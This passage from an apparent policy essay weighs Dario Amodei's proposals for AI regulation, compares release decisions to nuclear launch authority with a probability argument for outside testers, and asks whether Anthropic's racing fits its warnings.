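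The November essay partly answers him. It calls for the law to require evaluators and outside testing, with power to block a model. Unlike the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, its proposal would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Karpf could still object that the head of the leading company drafted the outline. That is a good reason for Congress to hear from other people before it chooses the thresholds, but a weak reason to reject rules that would bind Anthropic too.

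### Who decides on a release

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison often misleads but is useful on one point. The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Similarly, she writes, the heads of a few AI companies decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model comes later and indirectly, when people misuse it. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to launch a first strike, polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

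The two kinds of power differ in who can take them away. Americans elect their president, while the main check on Anthropic's founders is the trust that elects most of the company's board. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A company can at least withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a launched missile or published weights.

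Adding decision-makers also reduces the risk of a wrong launch if all of them must approve it, but raises the risk of a dangerous AI release if any of them can act alone. Suppose each decision-maker independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving something dangerous. If two people must both approve a launch, the chance of a wrong launch falls to 1 per cent. But if five companies each have a similarly dangerous model and any of them can release its own, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Szilard's first campaign failed in this way, because Joliot could publish regardless of what Fermi decided. An outside tester with the power to block a model would work more like the second person in a launch. If the tester were as fallible as the companies and judged independently, the 41 per cent would fall to about 5.

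### Warning about a product you control

In 1945 the atomic scientists' warning and their promise were consistent with each other, and little they did afterwards could change that, because they no longer controlled the bomb. AI leaders still control their models, so people can compare their words with their actions, and may reasonably doubt a warning from a leader who passes up precautions he could take.

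Amodei's reason for not stopping is that less careful companies or authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI. This is consistent with his warning if rivals would in fact take over, and if Anthropic's presence at the front reduces the danger more than its competition adds to it by speeding up development. The evidence that rivals would take over is good, since they release models that come close to Anthropic's. Szilard had much less evidence for the German lead he feared, and the German program turned out to be far behind the American one.

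The second is much harder to establish. Amodei says that Anthropic encourages other companies to adopt its safety practices, partly by asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He concedes that leading the field also accelerates it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to compete on building more powerful AI as well as on safety, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully. Many people who share his fears no longer accept faster AI development in return for Anthropic's influence on safety. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, had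 just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

Even if both premises are true, they justify staying in the race but not running it at full speed. A company that says it must stay in front can still give up some of its lead for safety, and a six-week delay does that. The 14-day wait is harder to reconcile with the warning, since Amodei thinks the law should require a wait at least four times as long. He can say that a longer wait would put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage unless its rivals also waited. That is the reason he gives for wanting a law, but it also means his company will knowingly take a risk he thinks the law should forbid.

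Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he does not say there what evidence would convince it. He also says the company will extend the delay if its progress on security and alignment is not good enough by January. If training starts on time, outsiders will need the evaluators to tell them whether Anthropic met that condition.
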